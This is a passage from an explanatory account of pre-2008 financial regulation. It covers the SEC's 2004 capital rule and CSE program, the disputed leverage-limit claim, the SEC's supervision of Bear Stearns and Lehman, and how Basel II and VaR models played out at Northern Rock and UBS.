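The SEC expected deductions to fall by about 40% on average, or $13 billion in total across the 11 firms it thought would apply. It estimated the benefit at $26 million a year, assuming the firms would move the $13 billion to businesses earning 0.2 percentage points more. The firms could have gained far more by using the freed capital to replace equity with debt. If equity cost 10% and debt 5%, as in the earlier Basel II example, replacing $13 billion of equity would have saved $650 million a year.

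The SEC also acknowledged that counting illiquid securities and unsecured debts "will reduce the liquidity standards" of the rule. It later reversed part of the change. Mary Schapiro, who became its chair in 2009, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that SEC staff would require standard charges on the less liquid mortgage and asset-backed securities, and the requirement took effect in January 2010. Broker-dealers owned by bank holding companies kept using the rest of the alternative calculation after the CSE program ended.

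### What the firms accepted in return

An investment bank that wanted the lower charges had to apply to the SEC, and its holding company had to sign an undertaking with these main terms:

- **Group-wide supervision.** The SEC could examine the holding company and any affiliate that had no other main regulator. The firm had to run a system for managing market, credit, liquidity, legal and operational risk across the whole group.
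- **A Basel capital ratio.** The holding company calculated its capital every month under the Basel standards. The SEC expected a ratio of at least 10% and required the firm to report an actual or likely breach.
- **A warning level for the broker-dealer.** The firm had to tell the SEC the same day if the broker-dealer's tentative net capital fell below $5 billion. The SEC would then decide whether to demand action.
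- **A liquidity pool.** The SEC expected the holding company to hold cash and highly rated debt that it could sell quickly. The firm worked out the amount from its own analysis, including stress tests.
- **Reports.** The firm sent the SEC monthly and quarterly reports on its finances and risks, backtests every quarter and audited accounts every year. It had to give notice within 24 hours of events such as the bankruptcy of an important affiliate.
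- **Approval of model changes.** The firm needed the SEC's consent before making a material change to its models or its risk controls.

Some of these terms were less strict than they appear. According to the GAO, SEC staff described the 10% ratio as the threshold for a well-capitalised institution and said it "was not a regulatory requirement". The SEC also let firms apply to count long-term debt as capital for up to three years, with a possible two-year extension, because it feared that replacing the debt all at once would disrupt the markets. Ordinary long-term debt doesn't absorb losses while a firm is still in business, so a ratio that includes it overstates the firm's cushion. The stress tests had to cover a credit downgrade and the loss of unsecured short-term loans, but in March 2008 Bear Stearns lost its secured funding too.

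The SEC had expected 11 firms to join, but seven did. It directly supervised five of them, the investment banks. The other two, Citigroup and JPMorgan, also used the alternative calculation for their broker-dealers, but the Federal Reserve already supervised their holding companies, so the SEC relied mostly on the reports they gave the Fed.

Any firm could leave the program by giving 45 days' notice, though it would then have had to accept higher capital charges and find another way to satisfy the European directive. The SEC could also revoke a firm's permission to use its models, restrict its business or make it go back to fixed haircuts. The SEC's position was still weak, because its authority over the holding company lasted only as long as the firm wanted the exemption. If the SEC had pushed a firm out, it would have lost its view of the group just when it was worried about it. By contrast,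 a bank holding company that disliked the Federal Reserve's demands could not opt out of supervision while it still owned a bank.

### The claim that the SEC abolished a 12-to-1 limit

After Bear Stearns collapsed, many people came to believe that the 2004 rule had removed a cap on investment banks' borrowing. The idea seems to have started with Lee Pickard, who directed the SEC division responsible for the net capital rule when the agency adopted the rule's modern form in 1975. In August 2008 he wrote that the old rule had limited broker-dealers to debt of about 12 times their net capital, and that they had kept well below that. He argued that they could not have taken on so much debt under that rule without first raising more capital. In September the *New York Sun* quoted him as calling the change the main reason for the investment banks' large losses.

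On October 3, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article, "Agency's '04 Rule Let Banks Pile Up New Debt", which reported that the exemption had freed billions of dollars that the firms held against losses. Over the following months, Alan Blinder, John Coffee, Niall Ferguson and Joseph Stiglitz gave versions of the same account, in which leverage rose from a limit of 12 or 15 to 1 to 30 or even 40 to 1. Hambrecht (2011), an investment banker, repeated the account but dated the change to 2002, writing that it let the firms go from 12 or 13 times their equity to 30. He also wrote that the earlier limits were only guidelines and that the existing rules "allowed almost unlimited leverage", which makes it unclear what limit the SEC had abolished.

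The claim is wrong about the rule. Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets from 2006 to 2009, explained why in a speech to the National Economists Club in April 2009. The 1975 rule gave broker-dealers a choice of two tests. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the SEC Office of Inspector General's audit of the CSE program, also describes them. Under the basic test, a broker-dealer's debt could not exceed 15 times its net capital, and it had to warn the SEC at 12 times, which is probably where the 12 came from. The other test required net capital of at least 2% of customer debts, and the big investment banks' broker-dealers used it both before and after 2004. The program left the 15-to-1 limit in place for firms that used the basic test.

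Even the basic test did not cap leverage in the usual sense of assets divided by equity, because it left out adequately secured debt. Investment banks borrow much of their money through repurchase agreements, in which a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan secured by the security. For example, a broker-dealer might have $2 billion of equity, of which $1 billion is left as net capital after deductions, along with $10 billion of unsecured debt and $40 billion of repurchase agreements. Its ratio under the basic test would be 10 to 1, well within the limit, but its total assets would be $52 billion, so its leverage would be 26 to 1. Leverage also rose in practice while the new rule was in force, with broker-dealers' total debt going from about 7.5 times their equity in 1975 to nearly 18 times in 1979, according to SEC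 figures from 1980.

The comparison also confuses the holding company with its broker-dealer. The figures of 30 to 1 and more came from the holding companies' published accounts, and the net capital rule had never applied to holding companies. This also weakens the more careful version of Pickard's argument. The old haircuts did make it expensive to hold illiquid mortgage securities in the broker-dealer, but a firm could always hold them in a London subsidiary or another affiliate outside the rule.

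### What happened to leverage

The GAO calculated the leverage of four of the five holding companies from their annual reports. These are the ratios of total assets to equity at the end of selected fiscal years:

| Year | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| 2001 | 17.1 | 23.3 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| 2003 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 17.2 |
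| 2004 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 33.4 | 30.7 | 31.9 |

Three of the four firms, all but Morgan Stanley, had higher leverage at the end of 1998, six years before the rule, than at the end of 2006. Every figure in the table is above 15, which is strong evidence that a cap of 12 or 15 to 1 did not limit the holding companies' leverage before 2004.

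The comparison with 1998 is weaker evidence that the program had no effect. Goldman's ratio halved between 1998 and 2000, so starting from 1998 makes later leverage look low. Between the end of 2003, the last year before the rule, and the end of 2006, leverage rose at all four firms, by 11% to 31%. By the end of 2007 it was 30% to 85% above its 2003 level. Some of the increase in 2007 came from losses, which reduce equity and so raise the ratio of assets to equity. The GAO's figures can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the boom, because credit was cheap throughout these years and the figures include no comparison group of similar firms outside the program.

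The models could have allowed more leverage by lowering haircuts. If a firm's model cuts its average haircut from 1% to 0.6%, the same $3 billion of capital supports $500 billion of securities instead of $300 billion. SEC staff told the GAO that the broker-dealers generally did not use the lower haircuts in this way. The staff said most of the firms' leverage came from customer loans, repurchase agreements and stock lending, which were secured, revalued daily and carried little market risk. Officials at one former CSE firm said it had not joined the program in order to borrow more. In its comments on the GAO's report, the SEC wrote that the broker-dealers' tentative net capital stayed fairly stable after they joined and rose significantly at some of them.

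All these witnesses had an interest in the answer, though they may well be right. Minimum capital rules matter less to firms that hold far more than the minimum, and the SEC had noted in 2004 that broker-dealers usually do. But the program could have affected borrowing even if the broker-dealers' capital did not fall, since a firm might have added more capital in a boom if the fixed haircuts had still applied. The phrase "little market risk" also leaves out a danger of secured loans. They are fairly safe for the lender, but a firm that depends on them overnight is in serious trouble if lenders stop renewing them.

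### The missing leverage limit

The better criticism is that the SEC set no leverage limit when it took on the five investment banks' holding companies, although these firms relied on models more than most banks did. The SEC had set out to make the program broadly consistent with the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank holding companies, but the Federal Reserve used a leverage ratio alongside the Basel ratio. To count as well capitalised, a bank holding company needed core capital of at least 4% of its total assets, with no adjustment for risk, so its assets could be at most about 25 times its core capital. The GAO reported that US bank regulators had kept leverage ratios after the Basel rules arrived partly as a cushion against errors in models and measurement.

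SEC staff gave the GAO two reasons against a leverage limit: it ignores differences in risk, and it encourages firms to move exposures off the balance sheet. The Basel Committee made similar arguments in 1988. These are sound reasons not to rely on a leverage limit alone, but they don't explain why a supervisor shouldn't use one alongside a risk-based ratio, as the Federal Reserve did.

A limit of 25 to 1 would have constrained the firms. On the GAO's figures, Morgan Stanley exceeded it from 2004, Lehman by the end of 2006, and all four firms by the end of 2007. The comparison is rough, because core capital differs slightly from equity and firms under a limit might have moved assets off their books. A limit also wouldn't have guaranteed safety, since Citigroup was subject to the Federal Reserve's ratio and still needed a government rescue.

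Bear Stearns, which is missing from the GAO's figures, reached leverage of about 33 to 1, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. It could still pass the Basel test. Suppose a firm has $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity. If its assets have an average risk weight of 30%, its risk-weighted assets are $99 billion and its capital ratio is just over 10%, before counting any subordinated or long-term debt as capital. The average weight depended heavily on the firm's own models. The SEC's inspector general found that Bear Stearns had met the program's capital requirements, and that SEC staff knew its leverage was high but made no effort to have it reduced.

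## What did the SEC see at Bear Stearns and Lehman, and why did it not act?

SEC staff saw most of Bear Stearns's weaknesses well before the firm collapsed in March 2008, and wrote many of them down. The fullest record is the audit that the SEC Office of Inspector General published six months later, at Senator Charles Grassley's request. The auditors hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, who read the staff's internal memos on Bear Stearns and the firm's regular filings.

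### A firm that met the requirements

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five investment banks in the program. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed after losing money on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people who don't meet the normal standards for income or credit history. From then on, SEC staff checked the firm's capital and liquidity every day.

The figures Bear Stearns sent the SEC looked good. Its capital stayed above the program's thresholds throughout, including the week it collapsed. Its liquidity pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008. An April 2006 agreement between the SEC and the UK's Financial Services Authority required the firm to hold $5 billion, compared with $10 billion for the larger firms.

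In the week of March 10, rumors spread that Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Lenders stopped renewing even their secured loans, and hedge funds that kept money at the firm moved it elsewhere. On Friday, March 14, JPMorgan relayed an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Bear Stearns, which, unlike a commercial bank, could not borrow there itself. The loan was not enough, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm. It eventually paid $10 a share for stock that had closed at $158 the previous April.

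### The flaw in the liquidity test

The stress test behind the liquidity pool measured whether a firm could survive a full year without unsecured loans. It assumed that lenders would keep making secured loans, though perhaps on worse terms.

Suppose an investment bank has a $20 billion pool, $15 billion of unsecured debt due within the year and $80 billion of repurchase agreements that its lenders renew every night. It passes the test because it can repay the $15 billion and have $5 billion left. Now suppose lenders decline to renew $30 billion of the repurchase agreements. The firm has to repay them in cash and gets its securities back. It can sell these the same day if they are Treasury bonds, but if they are mortgage securities that nobody is buying, it runs out of money after repaying the first $20 billion.

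The test also made a riskier way of borrowing look safer. If the same bank replaces $10 billion of its unsecured debt with overnight repurchase agreements, the amount it has to cover under the test falls from $15 billion to $5 billion, although its lenders can now withdraw their money much sooner. Bear Stearns began moving in this direction in November 2006, with a plan to borrow more against collateral. Its unsecured borrowing was also getting more expensive. By March 2008 one of its recent ten-year bonds yielded 4.6 percentage points more than Treasury bonds, up from 3.62 points at issue.

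Bear Stearns's own planners used a more cautious test than the SEC's. They tracked expected cash flows over 60 days and did not assume that secured lenders would always keep lending, although they did count on existing credit lines. As part of the 2006 plan, the firm also tried to get lenders to commit in advance. The auditors concluded that Bear Stearns had partly foreseen the kind of crisis that destroyed it.

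The SEC staff replied that no regulator had expected lenders to refuse good collateral, and that the auditors had ignored how hard it would be to hold enough cash for such an event. The objection to holding more cash is reasonable, since the bank in the example would need $95 billion to replace all its funding and would have little left to invest. But the SEC could have pressed firms to borrow for longer periods, so that fewer loans came due on any one night. It did so after Bear Stearns failed.

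The staff and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, maintained that Bear Stearns had plenty of capital and failed because it lost liquidity. The auditors thought it "entirely possible" that too little capital had made lenders unwilling to fund the firm. The rising cost of its bonds supports the auditors' view, since investors were pricing in a growing chance of default while the official capital ratio still looked healthy. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because lenders have more reason to pull their money from a firm whose equity could be wiped out by a 3% fall in its assets, even before that fall happens.

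### What the staff knew about the mortgages

Before Bear Stearns joined the program in November 2005, SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits, but they made no effort to cap the holdings. In their reply to the audit, they wrote that the SEC's job was to check that a firm measured and controlled its risks, not to dictate its business strategy. By that standard, Bear Stearns's poor risk measurement was a crucial problem, and the staff knew about it.

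The most serious gap was that the firm's VaR model left out the risk that credit spreads would widen on non-agency mortgages to prime and near-prime borrowers. Non-agency mortgages have no guarantee from a government-backed agency, and the credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand for bearing the risk of default. When spreads widen, prices fall. If a security loses 4% of its value for each percentage point that its spread rises, a three-point rise reduces its value by about 12%, but a VaR model without that factor leaves this risk out.

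Kyle found that the traders seemed to use their own models to hedge, while the risk managers calculated VaR with different ones. The VaR reported to the SEC therefore described a different risk from the one the traders thought they were taking. Bear Stearns used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its risk, which the Basel use test was supposed to prevent. Its trading desks sometimes held opposite positions in the same market, and the risk managers had trouble explaining how the desks' figures related to the firm's total.

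The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders and the people who built the models. Kyle acknowledged that this made communication easier, but it also made the checkers less independent. In 2006 their expertise was mainly in complicated derivatives, while the firm was investing more and more in mortgages. Senior risk managers left just as the mortgage models needed rethinking. Kyle concluded that the reviews of those models that should have been done before the subprime crisis were still unfinished when the firm collapsed.

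The staff disputed this last point, replying that Bear Stearns had presented three completed model reviews in September 2006, reviewed its mortgage models between then and December 2007, and hired a new head of model validation in September 2007. If so, some of this work continued well into the crisis, when the firm could no longer easily sell its holdings.

The audit also contains enough dates to compare what the staff learned with what they did.

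| When | What SEC staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bear Stearns had proposed stress tests for falling mortgage prices | The SEC approved the firm; Kyle found no evidence that it ran these tests before 2007 |
| April to June 2006 | A subsidiary had problems with the kinds of risk that later caused the subprime crisis | Staff did not press the firm to add a subprime collapse to its scenarios or to cut its subprime holdings |
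| Early 2007 | The firm wrote down its mortgage residuals, the slices of a loan pool that take the first losses; staff called it a meltdown | Staff did little to make the firm plan for losses spreading to safer mortgages |
| July 2007 | Losses had reached securities rated AAA, and the firm lost $570 million in the month | Kyle found no record that staff considered requiring a full capital deduction for more illiquid assets |
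| March 2008 | The firm was finding it harder and harder to borrow | Staff asked whether it was thinking of raising capital |

In their memos, the SEC staff never discussed the worst case, in which the mortgage market froze while falling house prices made the loans go bad. The staff responded that the memos were incomplete notes and that they had repeatedly discussed Bear Stearns's riskier mortgages with its risk officers. The firm did not add a recession led by falling house prices to its scenarios until late 2007.

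### Losses that the capital figures delayed

Kyle described an incentive to hold on to losing positions, which the 2004 rule made worse. In the earlier example, a firm with $100 million of an illiquid mortgage security subtracted only $6.6 million from its capital under the VaR method. Suppose the security would now sell for $80 million, but the firm still records it at $100 million. If the firm sells, it loses $20 million and gets back the $6.6 million deduction, so its capital falls by $13.4 million. It can avoid this by keeping the security and not admitting that the price has dropped. Under the old rule, the firm would already have subtracted the full $100 million, so selling would raise its capital by $80 million. As more firms hold on to losing positions, trading declines further and prices become even harder to establish.

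Something similar happened with Bear Stearns's loan to its High Grade hedge fund, one of the two that failed. Suppose a fund owes a bank $1.5 billion, has pledged mortgage securities worth $1.6 billion and owns nothing else. If the securities fall by 20%, they are worth $1.28 billion, and the bank loses $220 million. The bank bears almost all the risk, while any gains go to the fund. Kyle therefore argued that the bank should have to hold at least as much capital as if it owned the securities. He thought Bear Stearns may have used a smaller capital charge, and he found no sign that the staff pressed for a larger one.

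The staff replied that the collateral had been worth more than the loan and that Basel II did not require a full deduction. They may be right about the rule, but that doesn't make the capital charge adequate. Bear Stearns later took over much of the fund's remaining portfolio and wrote down its value.

### How the SEC supervised the firms

The SEC assigned a team of three people, called monitors, to review each firm. The office had about 13 people for five investment banks, so some must have worked on more than one team. The monitors relied mainly on regular meetings and informal talks with the firms' employees, and also read the firms' reports. They never spoke to the firms' directors or chief executives about how much risk those leaders were willing to take.

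A separate group was supposed to inspect the firms and verify what they said. The SEC approved four of the five investment banks for the program, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them. It did not inspect Bear Stearns's firm-wide risk management again before the firm collapsed. SEC staff said they had discussed the open issues with the firms and were comfortable with the answers.

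In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for these inspections from the SEC's inspection office to the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the rest of the program, so that monitoring and testing would be done together. But the division did not follow up on problems the inspectors had already found, because each group thought the other was responsible for them. Eighteen months later the division had not completed any inspections. It had seven inspection staff and nobody in charge of them. The staff responded that they had done the fieldwork for three inspections and that two of the reports were almost final.

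The SEC's rule also required each firm's outside accountants to report on its risk controls. The division let the firms' internal auditors do this instead. The inspector general's auditors found that the division had no explicit authority to allow this, and they doubted that the results were as thorough as the commissioners had intended. The staff believed that outside accountants would have been so afraid of lawsuits that they would only have worked through a checklist, whereas internal auditors would examine whether the controls were any good. Even if the staff were right, the firms' own employees were checking the firms' controls on the SEC's behalf. At Bear Stearns, inspectors had found in 2005 that the internal audit department was not keeping its working papers. The staff said the firm later corrected this, but the inspector general's auditors said nobody had verified the correction.

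The SEC was also slow to review Bear Stearns's public disclosures. The firm filed its 2006 annual report in February 2007, and the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance took seven and a half months to send questions about the firm's subprime holdings. Bear Stearns answered on January 31, 2008, more than three months late, and the division finished reading the answer in April, after the firm had collapsed. John White, the division's director, replied that it had sent its questions before its internal deadline and that Bear Stearns had begun disclosing more about its subprime holdings in October 2007. The division also did not know what information the monitors collected, so it never used that information.

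### The limits of the audit

The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim to explain why Bear Stearns failed, and it said it had no specific evidence that any of the problems it identified contributed directly to the collapse. Its auditors did not visit the firms or recalculate the capital and liquidity figures Bear Stearns reported, so the finding that the firm met its requirements depends on the firm's own numbers.

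The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed in its process, premises, analysis, and key findings." It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone at Bear Stearns about critical points, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part. The inspector general answered that the auditors had talked to the division's managers weekly, and sometimes daily, for five months and had often received incomplete answers.

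Some of the division's objections hold up. For example, the auditors cited Basel II's instruction that supervisors act on concentrated risks, but that instruction is about credit risk, and Bear Stearns's mortgage securities were a market risk. Still, the division did not deny that it had known about the growing mortgage holdings. It also agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, including one to be more skeptical of the firms' risk models.

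The public version has many redactions, some of which cover the weaknesses that inspectors found in Bear Stearns's models and the path of its capital ratio from April 2006 to March 2008. The full text has mostly surfaced second-hand. A press story, which a blog reposted under the title *shrinking capital ratios and growing* (2008), quoted from an unedited copy. The title suggests that the missing passage on the capital ratio described a decline, which would fit with the staff's question in March 2008 about raising capital. The story also reported that the staff had not pressured the firm, formally or informally, to raise capital.

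### Lehman Brothers

The auditors said little about Lehman Brothers because they had finished their fieldwork by September 15, 2008, when the firm announced that it would file for bankruptcy. Their comments were partly favorable. They noted that some people credited Lehman's managers with saving the firm in March, when Bear Stearns collapsed, by telling traders what to say to their trading partners.

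Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, gave a much more critical account of Lehman in March 2010. He found that the firm had repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits, raised them as its positions grew, and left large holdings of commercial property and private equity out of its stress tests. SEC staff knew that Lehman was over its limits but did not make it cut back. They had taken much the same approach to Bear Stearns's mortgages.

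On September 10, 2008, Lehman publicly reported a liquidity pool of about $41 billion. Two days later, according to Valukas, the firm could readily turn less than $2 billion of it into cash. Much of the rest was collateral that its clearing banks held and that Lehman could not easily get back. At Bear Stearns the SEC's test had left out a danger, while at Lehman the reported pool itself was wrong. A supervisor could have found that out by asking which assets the firm was free to sell that day.

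Lehman also made its leverage look lower. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it raised cash through repurchase agreements, recorded them as sales and used the cash to pay down debt. It reversed the transactions a few days later. Valukas found that this had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. In early 2006, SEC staff had suspected a milder form of the practice at Bear Stearns, that managers were still adjusting the balance sheet at the end of each quarter.

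### Why the staff held back

Cox's explanation was that the SEC had no legal power over the firms. In his response to the audit, he wrote that no law explicitly allowed the SEC to make investment bank holding companies report their capital, keep enough liquidity or limit their leverage. He also blamed the firms' freedom to leave the program. In July 2008, he had asked Congress for a mandatory system, with powers to set capital standards and make a firm sell lines of business.

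His own staff disagreed with him about how much they could do. They wrote that they had always believed the SEC could require a holding company to raise capital, shrink its balance sheet or sell assets, but Kyle thought they had acted as though they had no such mandate as long as the capital ratio stayed above 10%. Even without that power, they could have told Bear Stearns that it had too many mortgages or too little capital. Kyle found no sign that they had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008.

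After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC got the remaining firms to increase their liquidity and borrow for longer periods, under the same voluntary program and the same laws. This is further evidence against Cox's explanation. The firms were frightened by then and may have wanted to make these changes anyway, but it suggests that the staff could have got more out of them earlier if they had asked.

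Others thought the SEC had neglected the powers it did have. Representative Edward Markey had written a 1990 law under which the SEC ran a program to assess the risks of broker-dealers and their parent groups. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC criticized for poor oversight of brokerage firms*, he accused the agency of failing to implement the law diligently. In a companion audit, the inspector general found that nearly a third of the firms required to file reports under the program had not done so. Staff studied the filings of only six of 146 firms in any depth. Better filings would have told the SEC more about the groups, though it already knew a good deal about Bear Stearns and did little with that information.

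Understaffing better explains some of the failures. A handful of people could not inspect five global investment banks and check their mortgage models properly, and in 2008 the SEC asked Congress for money to expand the program from about 25 people to 40. But the staff had found time to record the growing mortgage holdings and the turnover among risk managers. A larger staff would have written more memos, but the division had no reliable way to make sure anybody acted on them. When the auditors asked about 20 issues that the staff had raised with the firms, the staff had to do detailed research to find out how some of them had ended.

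The evidence is stronger that the staff shared the firms' view of the world. They defended Bear Stearns's scenarios as normal for the industry and pointed out that the entire banking sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. The liquidity test rested on the belief, common among regulators at the time, that firms could always borrow against good collateral. Before the crisis, many people in the industry worried that American regulators were demanding too much capital. None of the SEC's published criteria for judging whether the program was working dealt directly with the failure of one of the firms and the damage it could do to the financial system.

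The staff compared themselves to people who had built a levee ten feet high when international standards called for eight, and then faced a fifteen-foot storm surge. The comparison is fair to the liquidity requirement, which went beyond Basel II, but it leaves out the warning signs the staff had seen. They knew in 2005 that the mortgage stress tests mattered and in 2006 that subprime loans could go wrong. They seem to have understood that a mortgage crisis was possible, but not to have been convinced that it could become big enough to justify overruling a firm's managers. They also believed that strategy was a matter for the firm, which gave them another reason not to intervene.

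There is less evidence that the industry had captured the SEC, meaning that staff put the firms' interests above the public's. Grassley raised the possibility when he asked for the audit. In an earlier Senate inquiry into the SEC's investigation of the hedge fund firm Pequot Capital Management, he had found that officials showed extraordinary deference to a witness because he was the head of Morgan Stanley. Grassley also asked why the SEC had dropped a possible enforcement case against Bear Stearns over how it valued mortgage investments, which the inspector general covered in a separate investigation. The audit found only that the program's staff worked closely with the firms and had no ethics manual like the one the SEC's inspectors had used since 1997.

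SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do the work of external ones and took the firms' answers on trust. They might have done this because they thought the people inside the firms understood the risks best, which was the main argument for using internal models, or because they had been captured and wanted to please the firms. The audit's findings fit the first explanation better, because the staff kept writing unflattering things about Bear Stearns in memos that they did not expect anyone outside the SEC to read.

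### The end of the program

On September 21, 2008, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. By then, Lehman was bankrupt, JPMorgan owned Bear Stearns, and Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. As SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority* pointed out, the SEC had no investment bank holding companies left to supervise.

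Compliance Week reported that the program officially ended on September 26, the day the inspector general's findings became public. In the SEC announcement, Cox said the past six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work."

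## What did model-based capital rules miss at banks in 2007 and 2008?

Basel II arrived too late to explain most of what went wrong in the crisis. European banks moved to it in 2007 and 2008. Alliance & Leicester, a British mortgage lender, had used it since January 2007, according to a results call transcribed by StatementDog. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), a much larger bank, said in mid-2007 that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank supervisor, had endorsed its plans to use the advanced approach from 2008 (American Banker, *Royal Bank Scotland 1st Half Table Of Financial Results*). Large US commercial banks calculated capital for their loans under Basel I throughout the crisis and used their own VaR models only for trading.

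| Institution | Rule for loans before trouble began | Rule for trading positions | Trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Basel I until mid-2007, then its own estimates with a floor | Not important to its business | Run in September 2007 |
| UBS | Basel I until the end of 2007 | Own VaR model | Write-downs from the second half of 2007 |
| Bear Stearns and Lehman | Basel II calculation under the CSE program | Own VaR model | March and September 2008 |
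| RBS | Basel I until the end of 2007, then the advanced approach with a floor | Own VaR model | Government rescue in October 2008 |
| Large US commercial banks | Basel I | Own VaR model | 2007 and 2008 |

Basel I still set lenders' capital requirements when they made most of the loans that went bad in 2007 and 2008. The requirements for US mortgage lenders such as Countrywide and IndyMac didn't depend on estimates of the probability of default, so the IRB approach can't have caused the American subprime boom. It also had nothing to do with UBS's trading losses.

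The IRB approach could still have done some harm. A bank that expected a lower requirement could plan to pay capital out to shareholders, or change its mix of assets to suit the new weights. A European bank that switched in January 2008 could have entered the worst months of the crisis with less capital than Basel I would have required, though the transitional floor limited the reduction to 10% that year. VaR models are a more plausible source of harm, because large banks had used them to set capital for about ten years.

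### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a building society, a lender owned by its customers, until it became a bank in 1997. It then grew by around 20% a year and specialised in home mortgages. *The Sub-Prime Crisis, the Credit Crunch, Northern Rock and Beyond* (Hall, 2009) gives its balance sheet for June 2007, when it had £113.5 billion of assets, including £87.9 billion of mortgages, and £1.95 billion of shareholders' equity, so its leverage was 58 to 1. It had only £30.1 billion of customer deposits and raised most of the rest of its funding by selling securities backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from other financial firms.

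Basel I allowed a mortgage bank to be leveraged 50 to 1. It gave mortgages a 50% risk weight, so £1 billion of them needed £40 million of capital. Only half of that had to be equity and published reserves, so £20 million of equity could support the £1 billion. Securitisation allowed the bank to increase its leverage further. In *The Failure of Northern Rock* (Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009), the finance professor Marco Onado attributed the gap between Northern Rock's total and risk-weighted assets to extensive regulatory arbitrage under Basel I.

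Basel II was expected to lower the capital requirement much further. In a trading statement reported in MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading*, Northern Rock said it expected to be "a major beneficiary of Basle II" and preferred to return the spare capital to shareholders through higher dividends. It was also considering selling its commercial loans, because the new rules changed how much capital each type of asset needed.

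The FSA approved Northern Rock's models at the end of June 2007. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, later told members of Parliament that the risk weight on its home mortgages had fallen from 50% to 15%. At 15%, £1 billion of mortgages needs £12 million of capital instead of £40 million. In July the bank raised its dividend by 30% and announced plans to buy back shares (The Irish Times, *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*, 2007). In the same announcement, it repeated a warning that higher funding costs would slow its profit growth.

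Very little of this capital could have left the bank before September. The transitional floor still required Northern Rock to hold 95% of its Basel I requirement that year, or £38 million for each £1 billion of mortgages, and the bank cancelled the higher dividend after the run. The approval therefore did not cause the run, but it shows how the managers and the FSA thought about capital. The managers believed they had capital to spare with equity of 1.7% of assets, and the FSA had just approved the models on which they based that belief.

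In August 2007, banks stopped lending to each other freely because nobody knew who held the losses on American subprime mortgages. Northern Rock could no longer sell its mortgage securities. The repayments it owed within three months exceeded the money it had coming in by more than £25 billion, about 13 times its equity, according to figures Onado cites. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008), *The run on the Rock*, describes how the BBC reported on the evening of September 13 that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and how long queues formed outside some branches the next day. Depositors took out around £3 billion in three days, and the queues disappeared only after the government guaranteed all existing deposits on September 17. By the end of December the bank owed the Bank of England more than £25 billion, and the government nationalised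 it in February 2008.

At the time of the run, the mortgages looked sound, and both the FSA and the governor of the Bank of England praised their quality to the Treasury Committee. The economist Willem Buiter doubted that any lender could expand so fast without lowering its standards, and the loans did begin to deteriorate in the summer of 2008. Even with a perfect estimate of the loans' risk, the IRB formula would not have captured the danger, because it has no input for how soon the bank must repay its own lenders. Basel II left funding to the second pillar, which relied on the supervisor's judgement.

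The Treasury Committee held the directors mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties because they had relied too heavily on wholesale funding (borrowing from financial markets instead of ordinary savers). It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. The Bank of England's April 2007 Financial Stability Report had already identified wholesale funding as a risk to banks if markets became less liquid. The FSA's approval came within about three months of that warning.

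Onado says that Northern Rock's capital was above the requirement throughout. But Property Week, summarising a story in *The Times* about the FSA's review of its own supervision, reported that the bank had breached capital rules six months before its collapse without telling shareholders, despite reporting a ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007. Shareholders took the FSA's approval of the bank's models as a sign of good health. NRSSG (2008), a group of the bank's small shareholders, complained that the FSA had "rubber stamped" the bank's Basel II capital only months before it needed help. The group had reason to stress this because it was arguing that the bank had been sound. However, the FSA had approved a way of measuring the risk of the bank's loans, not of its funding.

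### UBS

Most of the losses at UBS, the largest Swiss bank, came from securities that its models treated as nearly riskless. AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (April 1, 2008) put the bank's write-downs over nine months at $37.4 billion, the most any bank had reported. That month UBS published its own explanation, the *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*, which covered the $18.7 billion it had written down by the end of 2007. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* describes it as an overview of a report that the bank had already sent to its regulator. UBS therefore decided what the public saw, but much of it was unflattering.

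The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank makes a CDO by pooling securities, in this case mostly ones backed by American subprime mortgages, and dividing the income into slices. Losses fall on the lowest slice first and reach the highest only after all the others have been wiped out. UBS's investment bank built these deals and kept many of the highest slices, which were rated AAA, the top grade.

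The VaR model used a security's type and rating to choose a price history, then estimated the security's risk from how much those prices had moved over the previous five years. It did not use data on the underlying mortgages. Prices of AAA mortgage securities had hardly moved, so a very large holding added little to the bank's VaR. The holding also used up little of the traders' limits, which the bank set partly in terms of VaR.

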